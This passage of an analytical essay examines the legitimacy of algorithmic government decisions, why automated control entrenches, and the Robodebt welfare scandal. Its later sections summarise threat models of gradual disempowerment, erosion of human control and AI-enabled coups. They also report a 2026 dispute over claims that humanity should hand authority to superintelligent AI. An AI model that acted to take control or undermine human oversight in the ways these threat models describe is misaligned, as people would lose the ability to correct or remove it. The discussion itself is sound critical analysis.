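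Danaher says a rough idea of that kind would not be enough in government, for example if taxpayers knew only that a program picks out likely evaders. A state that respects people as equals, he argues, must let them examine and challenge the factors it uses against them. To do that, they need to know more than the program's general purpose, but not every technical detail.

The second premise is strongest for learned models, whose results even their programmers may be unable to explain. Danaher adds that governments and companies keep many systems secret, and that new programs are usually built on older ones written by other people. Only these last two obstacles apply to a short formula such as the one for housing benefit, and a government could remove the secrecy by publishing the formula.

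Danaher doubts that people should respond with what he calls resistance, meaning blocking or dismantling these systems. The technology is already widespread and often hard to notice. It can also help understaffed tax authorities find patterns across financial records that inspectors miss, which helps to pay for public services. It may sometimes treat people more fairly too. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automated profiling could protect minorities from the unconscious bias of human officials. Danaher doesn't fully accept this, because programmers can build their own biases into the code, but he thinks the possibility is serious enough to count against resistance.

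The alternative is accommodation, which means keeping the systems and finding some other way for people to take part. Danaher examines four versions:

- **Human review.** Reviewers can't assess a process that no human understands. If they are experts who do understand it, everyone else has to trust them, and the result is the epistocracy that Estlund rejected.
- **Drugs or implants that improve people's thinking.** Modest improvements might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but wouldn't let anyone follow a calculation with billions of components.
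- **Watching the authorities in return.** Citizens with cameras can collect evidence about officials, but not understand the software that officials rely on.
- **Giving each citizen a personal algorithm.** Most people would need experts to build it, and large organisations would still hold far more data. In the computer-assisted chess of the time, top-ranked players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too often. A citizen who did best by deferring to her own software would not be taking part in the decision either.

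Danaher also considers merging human minds with computers, which he calls fanciful. He finally suggests that combining legal limits on incomprehensible systems with some form of enhancement might work, but he isn't optimistic about getting the enhancement in time.

One reply is that human government is opaque too. No citizen understands every reason behind the decisions that affect her, and most people already rely on experts to explain them. Danaher agrees, but regards this as a compromise that people should improve on if they can. His answer is reasonable but limited. It also means that we should compare the software with the office it would replace, where claimants may never have known why one officer approved a claim that another refused.

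Volkov (2025) makes a more fundamental criticism in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads government to violate its duties to the public or the public's rights. A secret rule about the colour of office carpets wrongs nobody, but one about who loses housing benefit may prevent a claimant from preparing an appeal she has a right to make.

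That first step is convincing, and it improves Danaher's argument by identifying which kinds of secrecy matter. Volkov's second step is that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have these duties in the relevant sense, so standards devised for human rulers apply less strongly to them, and critics need new grounds for calling them illegitimate. This is harder to accept for the systems governments use now. A program has no duties to a claimant, but the housing agency running it still has the duties it had when clerks did the work. The philosopher Seth Lazar also places the duty on the agency. As summarized in MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, he argues that governing power must be widely known and open to challenge, and that opaque computing may make this impossible. Volkov's second step would matter more if an algorithm governed without an agency behind it.

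### Domination by a well-behaved power

The central claim of republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party, is that a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with her. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) traces the tradition's main complaint to ancient Rome and the Latin word *dominatio*. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave goes where he wants, but only because the master allows it, so he has to keep the master in a good mood.

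By Pettit's definition, quoted by Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. Locking an alcoholic's drinks cupboard at his own request limits what he can do but doesn't dominate him. To tell the difference in government, Pettit asks whether people can "more or less effectively contest the decision". Applied to an automated agency, the argument runs as follows:

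1. People are unfree when they are subject to a power that can interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not it does.
2. A public power is arbitrary unless those affected can effectively contest its decisions.
3. Some agencies use software to make decisions that people can't effectively contest.
4. People subject to those agencies are therefore unfree, even if every decision so far has been correct.

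The housing claimant may have received the right amount every month for ten years. But if the agency can change the formula overnight and no tribunal will hear her objection, she is like the slave in one respect, because she depends on the agency's continuing goodwill to pay her rent.

Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the same ideas to advertising and social media. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, because targeted advertisements on the couple's other devices would spoil the surprise. The man has changed his behaviour before any advertisement has appeared. The example is weakened by Hamilton's acceptance of Pettit's condition that unjust interference involves a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. Hamilton's own example of someone who doesn't meet this condition is a passenger who unknowingly takes another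 passenger's favourite seat. An advertising program that reveals a ring seems closer to that passenger than to the slave's master. Hamilton argues more convincingly that users have almost no means of holding the companies behind such programs to account.

Sparrow takes the argument to its extreme by imagining a superintelligent AI that always looks after people but that nobody could stop. In his view, people would be its pets, and "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Professor Luck, replying in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, accepts that people would be less free. He argues that this loss of freedom would not make their situation bad, provided that the AI tried to give them as much freedom as possible and interfered only for the right reasons. Few people would say that their housing agency meets those conditions, whatever the merits of his reply for a superintelligent AI.

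Sparks and Jayaram turn the republican argument against human officials, who in their view hold the arbitrary power that citizens most often meet. For example, police officers may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". The standard is vague and courts often defer to the officer, so the person stopped depends on how the officer chooses to interpret it. Pettit thinks such discretion is acceptable if people can contest decisions, have good grounds to trust the officials, and share equal influence over laws based on reasons that all can accept. Sparks and Jayaram think that even under these conditions, someone searched against her will is subject to another person's will.

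Defenders of automation offer three reasons why software is better than human decision-makers. It has no will or intentions, so it can't dominate anyone in Pettit's sense. It applies the same rule in every case, so people can plan their lives around the rule if it is public. And nobody has to flatter it or worry about its mood.

The first reason is weaker than it seems. A whip has no will either, but a person can use it to dominate others, and Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge that an automated system may likewise merely carry out the wishes of the people behind it. They discuss a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. If customers have no influence over the bankers, no way to contest the result, and no reason to accept the factors used, the algorithm only enforces the bankers' interests. They conclude that automation reduces domination when the public's representatives authorise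 the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone can accept.

These conditions bring the two sides close together, and Hamilton considers his argument compatible with theirs. They still disagree about appeals. An appeal to a human tribunal reintroduces the discretion that automation removed. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that this may be a reason to automate appeals as well, though they think automating only the first decision still helps. An automated appeal would help a claimant who says the program used the wrong income figure, but not one who says the rule should never have covered her case, because a second program with the same rule would give the same answer.

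Some republicans think that domination doesn't need a dominator. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Dorothea Gädeke's example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men as well as women, but the law would punish him effectively for attacking a man. On her account, women are dominated because their society gives them a lower standing, whether or not a mugger is there. If she is right, removing the official's will from a decision doesn't guarantee that domination ends. A perfectly consistent benefits program that treats all claims from single mothers as suspect gives those women a lower standing every time it runs.

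### When automation gives people more choice

Automatic enrolment is the clearest case in favour of automation. Under a reform that began in 2012, British employers must enrol eligible staff in a workplace pension, though staff can opt out. According to the Department for Work and Pensions, 55% of eligible employees were saving in a workplace pension in 2012 and 88% in 2021. Eligible staff don't have to know that the scheme exists, find the right form or persuade a manager to let them join.

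The same method can work for state benefits. Suppose a council knows from its housing records which families earn too little to pay for school meals. It can enrol their children and send each family a letter explaining how to decline. Under the old procedure, a mother had to discover the scheme, fill in a form about her income and perhaps explain herself to an official who could be unhelpful. Now her children get the meals unless she refuses them. By republican standards she is freer, because she no longer depends on anyone's goodwill to get what the law entitles her to.

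Some of the 88% of workers enrolled in the pension scheme probably never thought about it, and others might prefer to have the money now. The high enrolment rate is therefore better evidence that automation removed an obstacle than that people have more control over their lives. But employees who never think about their pension can still leave the scheme, which gives them more choice than workers who had no real chance to join the old one because they had never heard of it.

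Unlike the uncontestable housing program, automatic enrolment lets the employee or the mother cancel the result without giving a reason, and the default protects them if they do nothing. When a program stops a payment, the person affected loses the money and then has to persuade somebody to restore it. An agency can use the same records and software for both, so the technology alone doesn't determine whether people gain or lose freedom.

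### Code that nobody can disobey

A driver can break a speed limit, but not if a device cuts the engine at that speed. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made this distinction for computer code, in a passage that *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (Brownsword, 2006) quotes. Lessig observes that people decide whether to conform to an ordinary rule. A password removes that decision because they can't get into the system without it. He writes that "there is no civil disobedience" where the code works well.

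Brownsword, also a legal scholar, develops this into a moral argument:

1. People act morally when they do the right thing because it is right, and this requires that they could have done something else.
2. Technology can make the wrong act impossible instead of merely forbidding it.
3. Where it does so, people no longer choose to do right, even if the rule is a good one.

Brownsword compares two imaginary societies. On the "East coast", regulators make rules, and citizens can shape the moral character of their community first by debating the rules and then by deciding whether to follow them. On the "West coast", regulators use technology to make wrongdoing impossible, and citizens have neither chance. Brownsword still can't bring himself to choose the West coast, even though its regulators always mean well and he lets the person choosing between the coasts specify the moral code that the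 technology will enforce.

Brownsword's example of a wrongdoer is Alex, the violent teenager in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, whom the state conditions until he is unable to do harm. The prison chaplain objects that Alex can no longer make moral choices. Brownsword sympathises with the chaplain, but points out that Alex's victims have an interest in staying alive, and that nobody can lead a moral life without being alive. A society that leaves Alex free to choose violence puts other people at risk.

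Brownsword considers two compromises. In the first, regulators might use technology only to catch offenders, which leaves everyone free to offend. But if detection is nearly certain, people will obey out of fear and have little chance to show that they would have obeyed anyway. In the second, regulators might use technology to prevent only the most serious harms, leaving people free to commit minor ones. He reaches no firm conclusion. *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling* also takes a middle position, that technological control of crime may challenge moral community but people should not reject it outright.

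Physical things such as locked doors have always limited what people can do, and Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, warn against exaggerating how new automated limits are. They nevertheless accept the distinction Brownsword relies on. In their account, a rule gives people guidance only if they could realistically break it. If satellite positioning keeps a golf cart on its path, the driver therefore receives no instruction. She stays off the grass without showing any consideration for it, though this is only a small loss to her moral life.

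Automating most benefits decisions does little to reduce claimants' freedom to choose whether to follow a rule, because they never had that choice about the income formula. The caseworker loses more of this freedom. If the software doesn't let her override the result, she can't break the rule for a claimant who is about to lose their home, as a clerk with a rule book could, so she is no longer responsible for following it either.

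*Computerization, Discretion, Freedom* (Bratus and Shubina, 2015) describes what happens when professionals need to break a rule and can't. In one hospital, a nurse needed drugs for a critically ill patient, but the automated cabinet's keyboard was unresponsive and the cabinet displayed a message about a printer. The emergency trolley held drugs for cardiac arrest but not the ones needed to prevent it. Staff found some of the drugs on top of another cabinet, and a runner brought the rest from the pharmacy. The patient improved. Nurses then began hoarding drugs, which defeated the hospital's aim of controlling its stock. Bratus and Shubina argue that people learn helplessness when they can't bend a rule they can see they should bend.

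The hospital case is a good argument for letting staff bypass a machine, but it depends on the machine failing. Brownsword's argument applies even when the machine works correctly, so it is harder to answer with better engineering.

### What accuracy and explanation can settle

Suppose the housing program never misapplies its formula and every claimant receives a true explanation in plain language. Danaher's argument would then be much weaker, because his main objection was that people couldn't understand the decision. The explanation would also satisfy any duty to give reasons, so on Volkov's account the agency's opacity would no longer wrong anyone by denying them reasons. But an explanation sent after the decision doesn't let citizens participate in making it, though they might participate by debating and voting on the formula.

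People also have to be able to use the explanation. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk examines two common proposals. One is counterfactual explanation, which tells people what would have changed the result, for example that a claimant would have qualified if she had earned £40 less. The other is transparency about how the system works. Pamuk argues that both promise to empower individuals but create problematic relationships of dependence. The claimant can't tell from the £40 figure whether the agency should count that income at all, and if the agency publishes its code, she needs a programmer to read it. Danaher's worry about experts therefore still applies unless people can check the explanation themselves or through someone who answers to them.

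Arendt's and Pettit's arguments both still apply. An accurate letter explains the decision to the claimant, but it doesn't give her a person who must defend it or a body with the power to change it. A government could meet both objections by creating a responsible official and an effective appeal, without making the software any more accurate. Neither change would address Brownsword's argument, because the caseworker still couldn't have acted differently. How much weight that argument deserves depends on what people would have done if they had had the choice.

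People may have reason to contest a correct decision, because "correct" here means only that the program applied the formula properly. The five-week wait for Universal Credit was correct in that sense. A claimant who accepts every figure in her letter may still think the formula is unjust, and a better explanation gives her clearer grounds for saying so.

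## Why is automated control hard to undo?

Entrenchment happens when an arrangement becomes too expensive or difficult to reverse, even if nobody planned it. A claimant may convince everyone, including the minister, that the housing formula is unjust, and the agency may still keep the software because it can no longer manage without it. The agency usually keeps the legal right to go back to manual work, but doing so becomes harder and more expensive every year.

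### How an agency becomes dependent

After automating, an organization usually first loses the staff and records it would need to return to manual work. Suppose the housing agency had 200 caseworkers and keeps 30 of them to answer the telephone. Within a few years, most of the others have retired or found different jobs, and those who stayed are out of practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators were. The agency could hire new people quickly, but it would have few experienced caseworkers left to train them. It also loses information that nobody thought valuable. A caseworker might once have noted that a tenant's income looked high in December because she had sold her car, but the new database has no field for that explanation.

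The same thing may be happening in software companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). The company's engineers would have a lot of unfamiliar code to take over if they had to work without Claude, even if they still know how to program.

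Meanwhile, other organisations start to rely on the output. The council's school-meals program uses the housing award, a charity accepts the award letter as proof of low income, and landlords' software is set up for rent to arrive on the first of the month. To stop its program safely, the agency has to find all these users, some of whom it may not know about, and give them a replacement. Even so, people can sometimes stop a system that others rely on, as AWS did after its outage, if they have another way to do the job.

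If a contractor holds the code, the agency can't change a rule without the contractor's help, and the contractor can set the price. The contractor may also shut down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how known security flaws in power and water systems go unrepaired for years or even decades because operators can't interrupt the service, the developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. The paper is concerned with hackers, but each of these obstacles could also stop an agency from removing an unjust rule.

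Competition can also discourage companies from slowing down. If one insurer pays staff to read every refusal before sending it and another doesn't, the careful insurer has to charge more or earn less. A law that requires every insurer to do the same removes that disadvantage. A public agency has no rivals, but the finance ministry may cut its budget by the expected savings before the software works. A manager who later wants the caseworkers back has to ask for new money.

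Finally, the people who gain from the system defend it. The contractor wants its contract renewed, and the minister has already announced the savings. Claimants with simple cases may now get their money in a day instead of six weeks, which gives them good reason to oppose a return to the old procedure. The people the software harms are often fewer and more scattered, and may not know that others have had the same trouble.

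### A worked example

Suppose automation saves the agency a steady £1 million a year. Going back to manual work would cost £1 million after one year, and that cost rises by £1 million each year as more staff leave and more organisations connect to the system. The agency plans five years ahead, so it will go back only if the harm it would prevent in those five years is greater than the savings it would lose plus the cost of going back.

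The agency goes back if *Nh* > *Ns* + *R*, or equivalently *h* > *s* + *R*/*N*, where *h* is the yearly harm, *s* is the yearly saving, *R* is the cost of going back and *N* is the number of years in the planning period.

| Years since automation | Yearly saving | Cost of going back | Yearly harm above which the agency goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1m | £1m | £1.2m |
| 3 | £1m | £3m | £1.6m |
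| 7 | £1m | £7m | £2.4m |
| 10 | £1m | £10m | £3.0m |

Suppose the software does £2 million of harm a year by stopping payments that people are entitled to. That is twice what it saves, so the agency should never have installed it. If officials discover the harm after three years, they go back to manual work, but if they discover it after seven, they keep the software even though it works as badly as before.

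The agency correctly ignores money it has already spent and compares only future costs, but it looks just five years ahead. If it planned twenty years ahead, the threshold after seven years would be £1.35 million, and it would go back. Short budget cycles therefore help entrench automated control.

The example optimistically assumes that the agency counts claimants' losses as its own. If it considered only its own budget, it would never go back. The example is too pessimistic in other ways. The cost of going back may level off once the last experienced caseworker has left, and the agency might be able to correct the faulty rule for much less than abandoning the software would cost.

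### Winner on machines and political arrangements

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people can judge machines by the "specific forms of power and authority" they embody, as well as by their efficiency. Sometimes the design or arrangement of a device settles a dispute within a community. Other technologies seem to require a particular kind of political relationship, or at least to fit it unusually well. Winner's example is the atomic bomb, which is so dangerous that any society that has one needs a strict chain of command to control it.

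Removing a machine doesn't necessarily restore the arrangement it replaced. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick installed moulding machines at his reaper factory in Chicago. Unskilled workers could operate them, but the castings were worse than before and cost more. Winner explains that McCormick was fighting the skilled moulders' union. He abandoned the machines after three years, but by then he had destroyed the union.

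Such a result can occur without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that reduced costs but suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against the small growers.

He also explained that people have the widest choice when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit later make the choice hard to change. For this reason, he compared technical innovations to laws that set a framework for many generations. The agency in the worked example has the same problem, since it could have avoided all the harm by asking harder questions before it bought the software.

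Winner's most famous example is also his least reliable. He repeated a story that Robert Moses, who planned New York's roads and parks, had low bridges built on Long Island so that buses could not take poor and Black people to the beaches. Bernward Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, concluded that the story was contrary to fact. His finding is a good reason for caution about designers' motives, but it weakens the point about entrenchment less, because a low bridge stops tall vehicles whatever its builder intended.

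Critics of such arguments say the social and economic system around a technology matters, not the technology itself. Winner saw "an obvious wisdom" in this but thought it incomplete. Ministers and managers chose the housing formula, for instance, but the software can keep applying it long after they leave.

### Gradual disempowerment

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied similar reasoning to whole societies in 2025, in an argument they called gradual disempowerment. It runs roughly as follows:

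1. Economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well, partly because they needed people's labour and cooperation.
2. AI can increasingly replace that labour and cooperation.
3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
5. People could therefore lose control of their societies permanently, even if AI systems never rebel and nobody stages a coup.

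A company that needs workers has to pay them enough to stay, and they can strike. If AI does the work, a strike costs the company nothing. Culture has depended on people to write songs, report the news and pass on ideas. If AI systems produce most of this material and adjust it to whatever spreads best, culture may drift away from what is good for the people who consume it. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a selfish government has some reason to keep its population healthy, educated and reasonably content. A state that gets its revenue from automated companies and its services from software has less reason to do so.

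The fourth step makes the process hard to reverse. Suppose voters want to tax the automated companies and share the proceeds. The companies can pay for campaigns against the tax, and AI-written news may persuade many voters that the tax would ruin them. People would need political influence to regain their economic influence, but they would have lost some of both.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions Kulveit and colleagues' first step, that today's institutions broadly satisfy people's preferences. It argues that people may comply with a system only because they can't reject or change it. This is a fair criticism, but the argument still works with a weaker first step, that people's labour and cooperation give them some bargaining power. People whose institutions already ignore them have less to lose, but AI could also take away the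 bargaining power they would need to improve those institutions.

### Erosion of control

Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might stop serving people. People might then be unable to stop those institutions because of what Hendrycks and colleagues call "erosion of control". In their account, it begins when companies that let AI guide their decisions outpace competitors that don't, and managers who try to supervise every decision can't keep up with the pace of business. At first the AI systems write emails and handle administration. Later they run departments and supply chains too complex for any person to manage, and companies need still more AI to compete.

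Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of small, apparently sensible decisions that each save time or money but together leave AI systems in effective control. Eventually, essential services and markets can't operate without AI, and people have lost the skills to take over. The paper compares this to the power grid, which a country can't switch off without immense harm. Armed forces become dependent in the same way, because a government that removed AI from its defences would be weaker than its rivals.

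This is the worked example on a national scale, with going back becoming harder until nobody is willing to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible future and don't measure how fast this is happening. Their comparison with the power grid suggests a less bleak outcome. Nobody can switch off the whole grid, but governments regulate its owners, and engineers can replace one power station at a time. Similarly, a society that depends on automation can still control it if people can change individual parts of the system.

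### Rulers who no longer need consent

Automation could also entrench a ruler. Even dictators depend on other people, as Arendt observed in her remark about robot soldiers. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, starts from the same point. A ruler with enough automated soldiers and officials could act without the consent of the people they replaced.

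The report covers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. According to the report, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects are most likely to attempt a coup, and established democracies are also at risk.

A ruler who has taken power this way might be very hard to remove. Many dictators fall when the army changes sides, which an automated army might never do. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI surveillance might produce an "unshakable totalitarian regime", presumably because the state could identify opponents before they could organise.

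Such a ruler would still need people to build, power and repair the machines, at least until machines could do that too. But it is easier to reward or threaten a few hundred technicians than an entire army. Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide, but only as long as the ruler couldn't retrain the system.

### Do people keep the final say?

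The most direct objection to these arguments is that people who delegate work keep the right to take it back. Shareholders can replace a company's directors, and voters can elect a government that repeals the law behind a program. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate a great deal may still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their view, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic way of regaining it.

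Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that a legal right is of little use if exercising it causes a disaster. Voters can choose a party that promises to close the housing program, but if closing it would stop rent payments to a million households, the new minister will probably keep it. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this reply, since they ask whether people's rights are effective and their alternatives realistic. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts that differ between systems, such as whether a particular agency could still change its software.

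Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, objects that people have lost power more slowly than many expected. In a Harvard lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he imagined going back five or ten years and describing today's AI to people who already thought machines would inevitably take over. He suggested they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment and much less human influence than there is now. Ball admits he could be wrong, particularly if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete those run by people.

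This is good evidence against confident predictions of rapid change. But employment is a poor measure of control, since people can lose authority while keeping their jobs. Going back can also get harder for years before anyone tries it and notices.

AI might also help people supervise their governments. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist whose lab builds experimental tools for self-government, argues that people can use AI to reinvent how they govern themselves. For example, a tenants' group might use AI to compare thousands of housing decisions and find a pattern that no single claimant could see.

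In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) interviews two law professors, Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, who take nearly the opposite view. They argue that the design of AI systems, including automated decision tools, is fundamentally incompatible with the rule of law, universities and a free press, even when nobody misuses them. That seems too sweeping, since a program that calculates benefits under a published rule needn't undermine the rule of law if a tribunal can correct it. A narrower worry, close to Danaher's about personal algorithms, is harder to dismiss. If a tenants' group uses AI to check an automated system but can't check the AI's findings, it depends on a second system to supervise the first.

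### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should deliberately give up some control. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quoted an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, to end up ruling humanity. The employee didn't want this but saw no alternative once such a system existed. A week later, Ball published his lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), stressing that he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. Ball thinks many in the industry believe that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society, and he rejects this "silent consensus."

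On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, according to people familiar with internal discussions (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The article also quoted February remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who favoured handing decisions to AI when lives or safety depend on them. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

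Executives at other companies had already spoken against handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which describes how competition could produce a handover that nobody wants. If that account is right, competition could lead even executives who disapprove of a handover to bring one about.

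Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared rule by AI to autocracy, arguing that efficiency justifies neither. He opposed letting AI govern society, but thought that letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was clearly desirable in many cases. He also said that companies might have to slow or stop some uses, for example if AI was helping to build its successors without adequate human supervision.

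Amodei also criticised his rivals for repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that support for a handover to AI is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

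The stated positions of Amodei, Altman and Wang are closer than the argument suggests. All three say that AI shouldn't take over the running of society, and all three work for companies that sell software to do more of society's work. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but a task can become a form of government. For example, if officials can no longer change the program that calculates housing benefit or work without it, the program also determines who can pay the rent.

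On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In a short commentary with the same title, Stephen Downes (2026) thought this amounted to having no limits, since OpenAI described the limits as "evolving".

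In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that most AI companies know a handover is a bad solution but have nothing better to offer. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. Companies would be refusing at the stage when, according to Winner, people have the most choice, but every competitor would have to refuse too.

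## What happened when welfare agencies automated debts and fraud findings?

Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands automated parts of their welfare administration. Each then demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed little or nothing. Australia and Michigan used fixed rules simple enough to apply by hand. The Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases, but most of the damage there came from a harsh repayment rule and from the officials and judges who upheld it.

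### Robodebt in Australia, 2015 to 2019

Australia's Department of Human Services developed a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover benefits overpaid since the financial year 2010–11. The benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office totals for longer periods. The department's software compared those totals with the earnings people had declared when they claimed.

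barnoldlaw (2023), a legal blog, sets out what happened next. The software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights under review, which often covered whatever employment period the employer had indicated. If the average came to more than a recipient could earn without losing benefit, the department assumed that it had overpaid her and raised a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights at work and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights and claims A$500 in each. Suppose also that the benefit falls by half of any income above A$150 a fortnight. She has followed the rules and owes nothing.

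Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each. That is A$850 above the limit, so her benefit appears to have been A$425 too high in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed. The department bills her for A$5,525 (13 × A$425) of the A$6,500 she received.

Suppose a second woman really earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, and claims A$500 in 13 of them without declaring her wages. She owes exactly the amount on the first woman's bill.

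| | Worked, then claimed | Worked all year while claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Benefit received | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt by averaging | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

No calculation based on the yearly total can distinguish between these women. The department needed to know when each of them had earned the money, but it used averaging to guess. The guess is right for people with steady wages, who are unlikely to be moving on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, called the practice "completely flawed" in an article for Austaxpolicy. He noted that it worked particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

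Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked into mismatches and could ask an employer for wage records. Robodebt removed most of that work. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, law professor Carney (2026) writes that the software issued overpayment notices without a human decision-maker, and recipients had to deal with what the government first called its "Online Compliance Intervention". Besides the averaging itself, Carney identifies two legal faults in the scheme, which reversed the onus of proof and raised debts without evidence to support them.

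The woman in the example would have had to prove that she earned nothing while she was claiming. The inquiry's report, in a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia, criticised the department for asking people to establish their earnings for periods up to five years earlier, when nobody had warned them to keep records. Some recipients couldn't answer the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Markers on the department's files should have excluded some vulnerable people or brought them extra help, but the markers often lapsed and staff applied them inconsistently. The department also passed some debts to private collection agencies.

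Counts of the victims vary, partly because some people received several debts and only some joined the later lawsuits. Carney, citing the inquiry, reports 794,000 false or legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, or about A$2,200 per debt. SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) that some recipients went without food and some died by suicide.

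Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the scheme continued for three more years. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging in individual appeals, but each ruling corrected only one person's debt, so the department could comply and keep sending the same calculation to everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, questioned the scheme's legality again in 2018 and accepted the department's explanations. In November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. That month, in a case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, the Federal Court made orders that treated a debt decision of this kind as legally irrational. The government reduced the affected debts to zero in 2020, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised.

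A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by Prime Minister Albanese and his colleagues. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said that staff should generally not pursue a debt while the recipient is disputing it, and that the government should restore a six-year limit on recovering debts. It also recommended publishing important first-level tribunal decisions, which would make it harder for an agency to keep losing the same argument unnoticed.

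Compensation took longer. An initial class action settled for A$112 million. Lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new information, and in June 2026 a judge approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. The two settlements bring the government's total cost to about A$2.4 billion.

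Parliament passed a law in September 2026 on compensation for robodebt victims (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). It was meant to exempt the payments from tax and from income tests, so that recipients would not lose benefits because the government had compensated them (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that financed the lawsuit has gone to an appeals court over its own share of the payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

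### MiDAS in Michigan, 2013 to 2015

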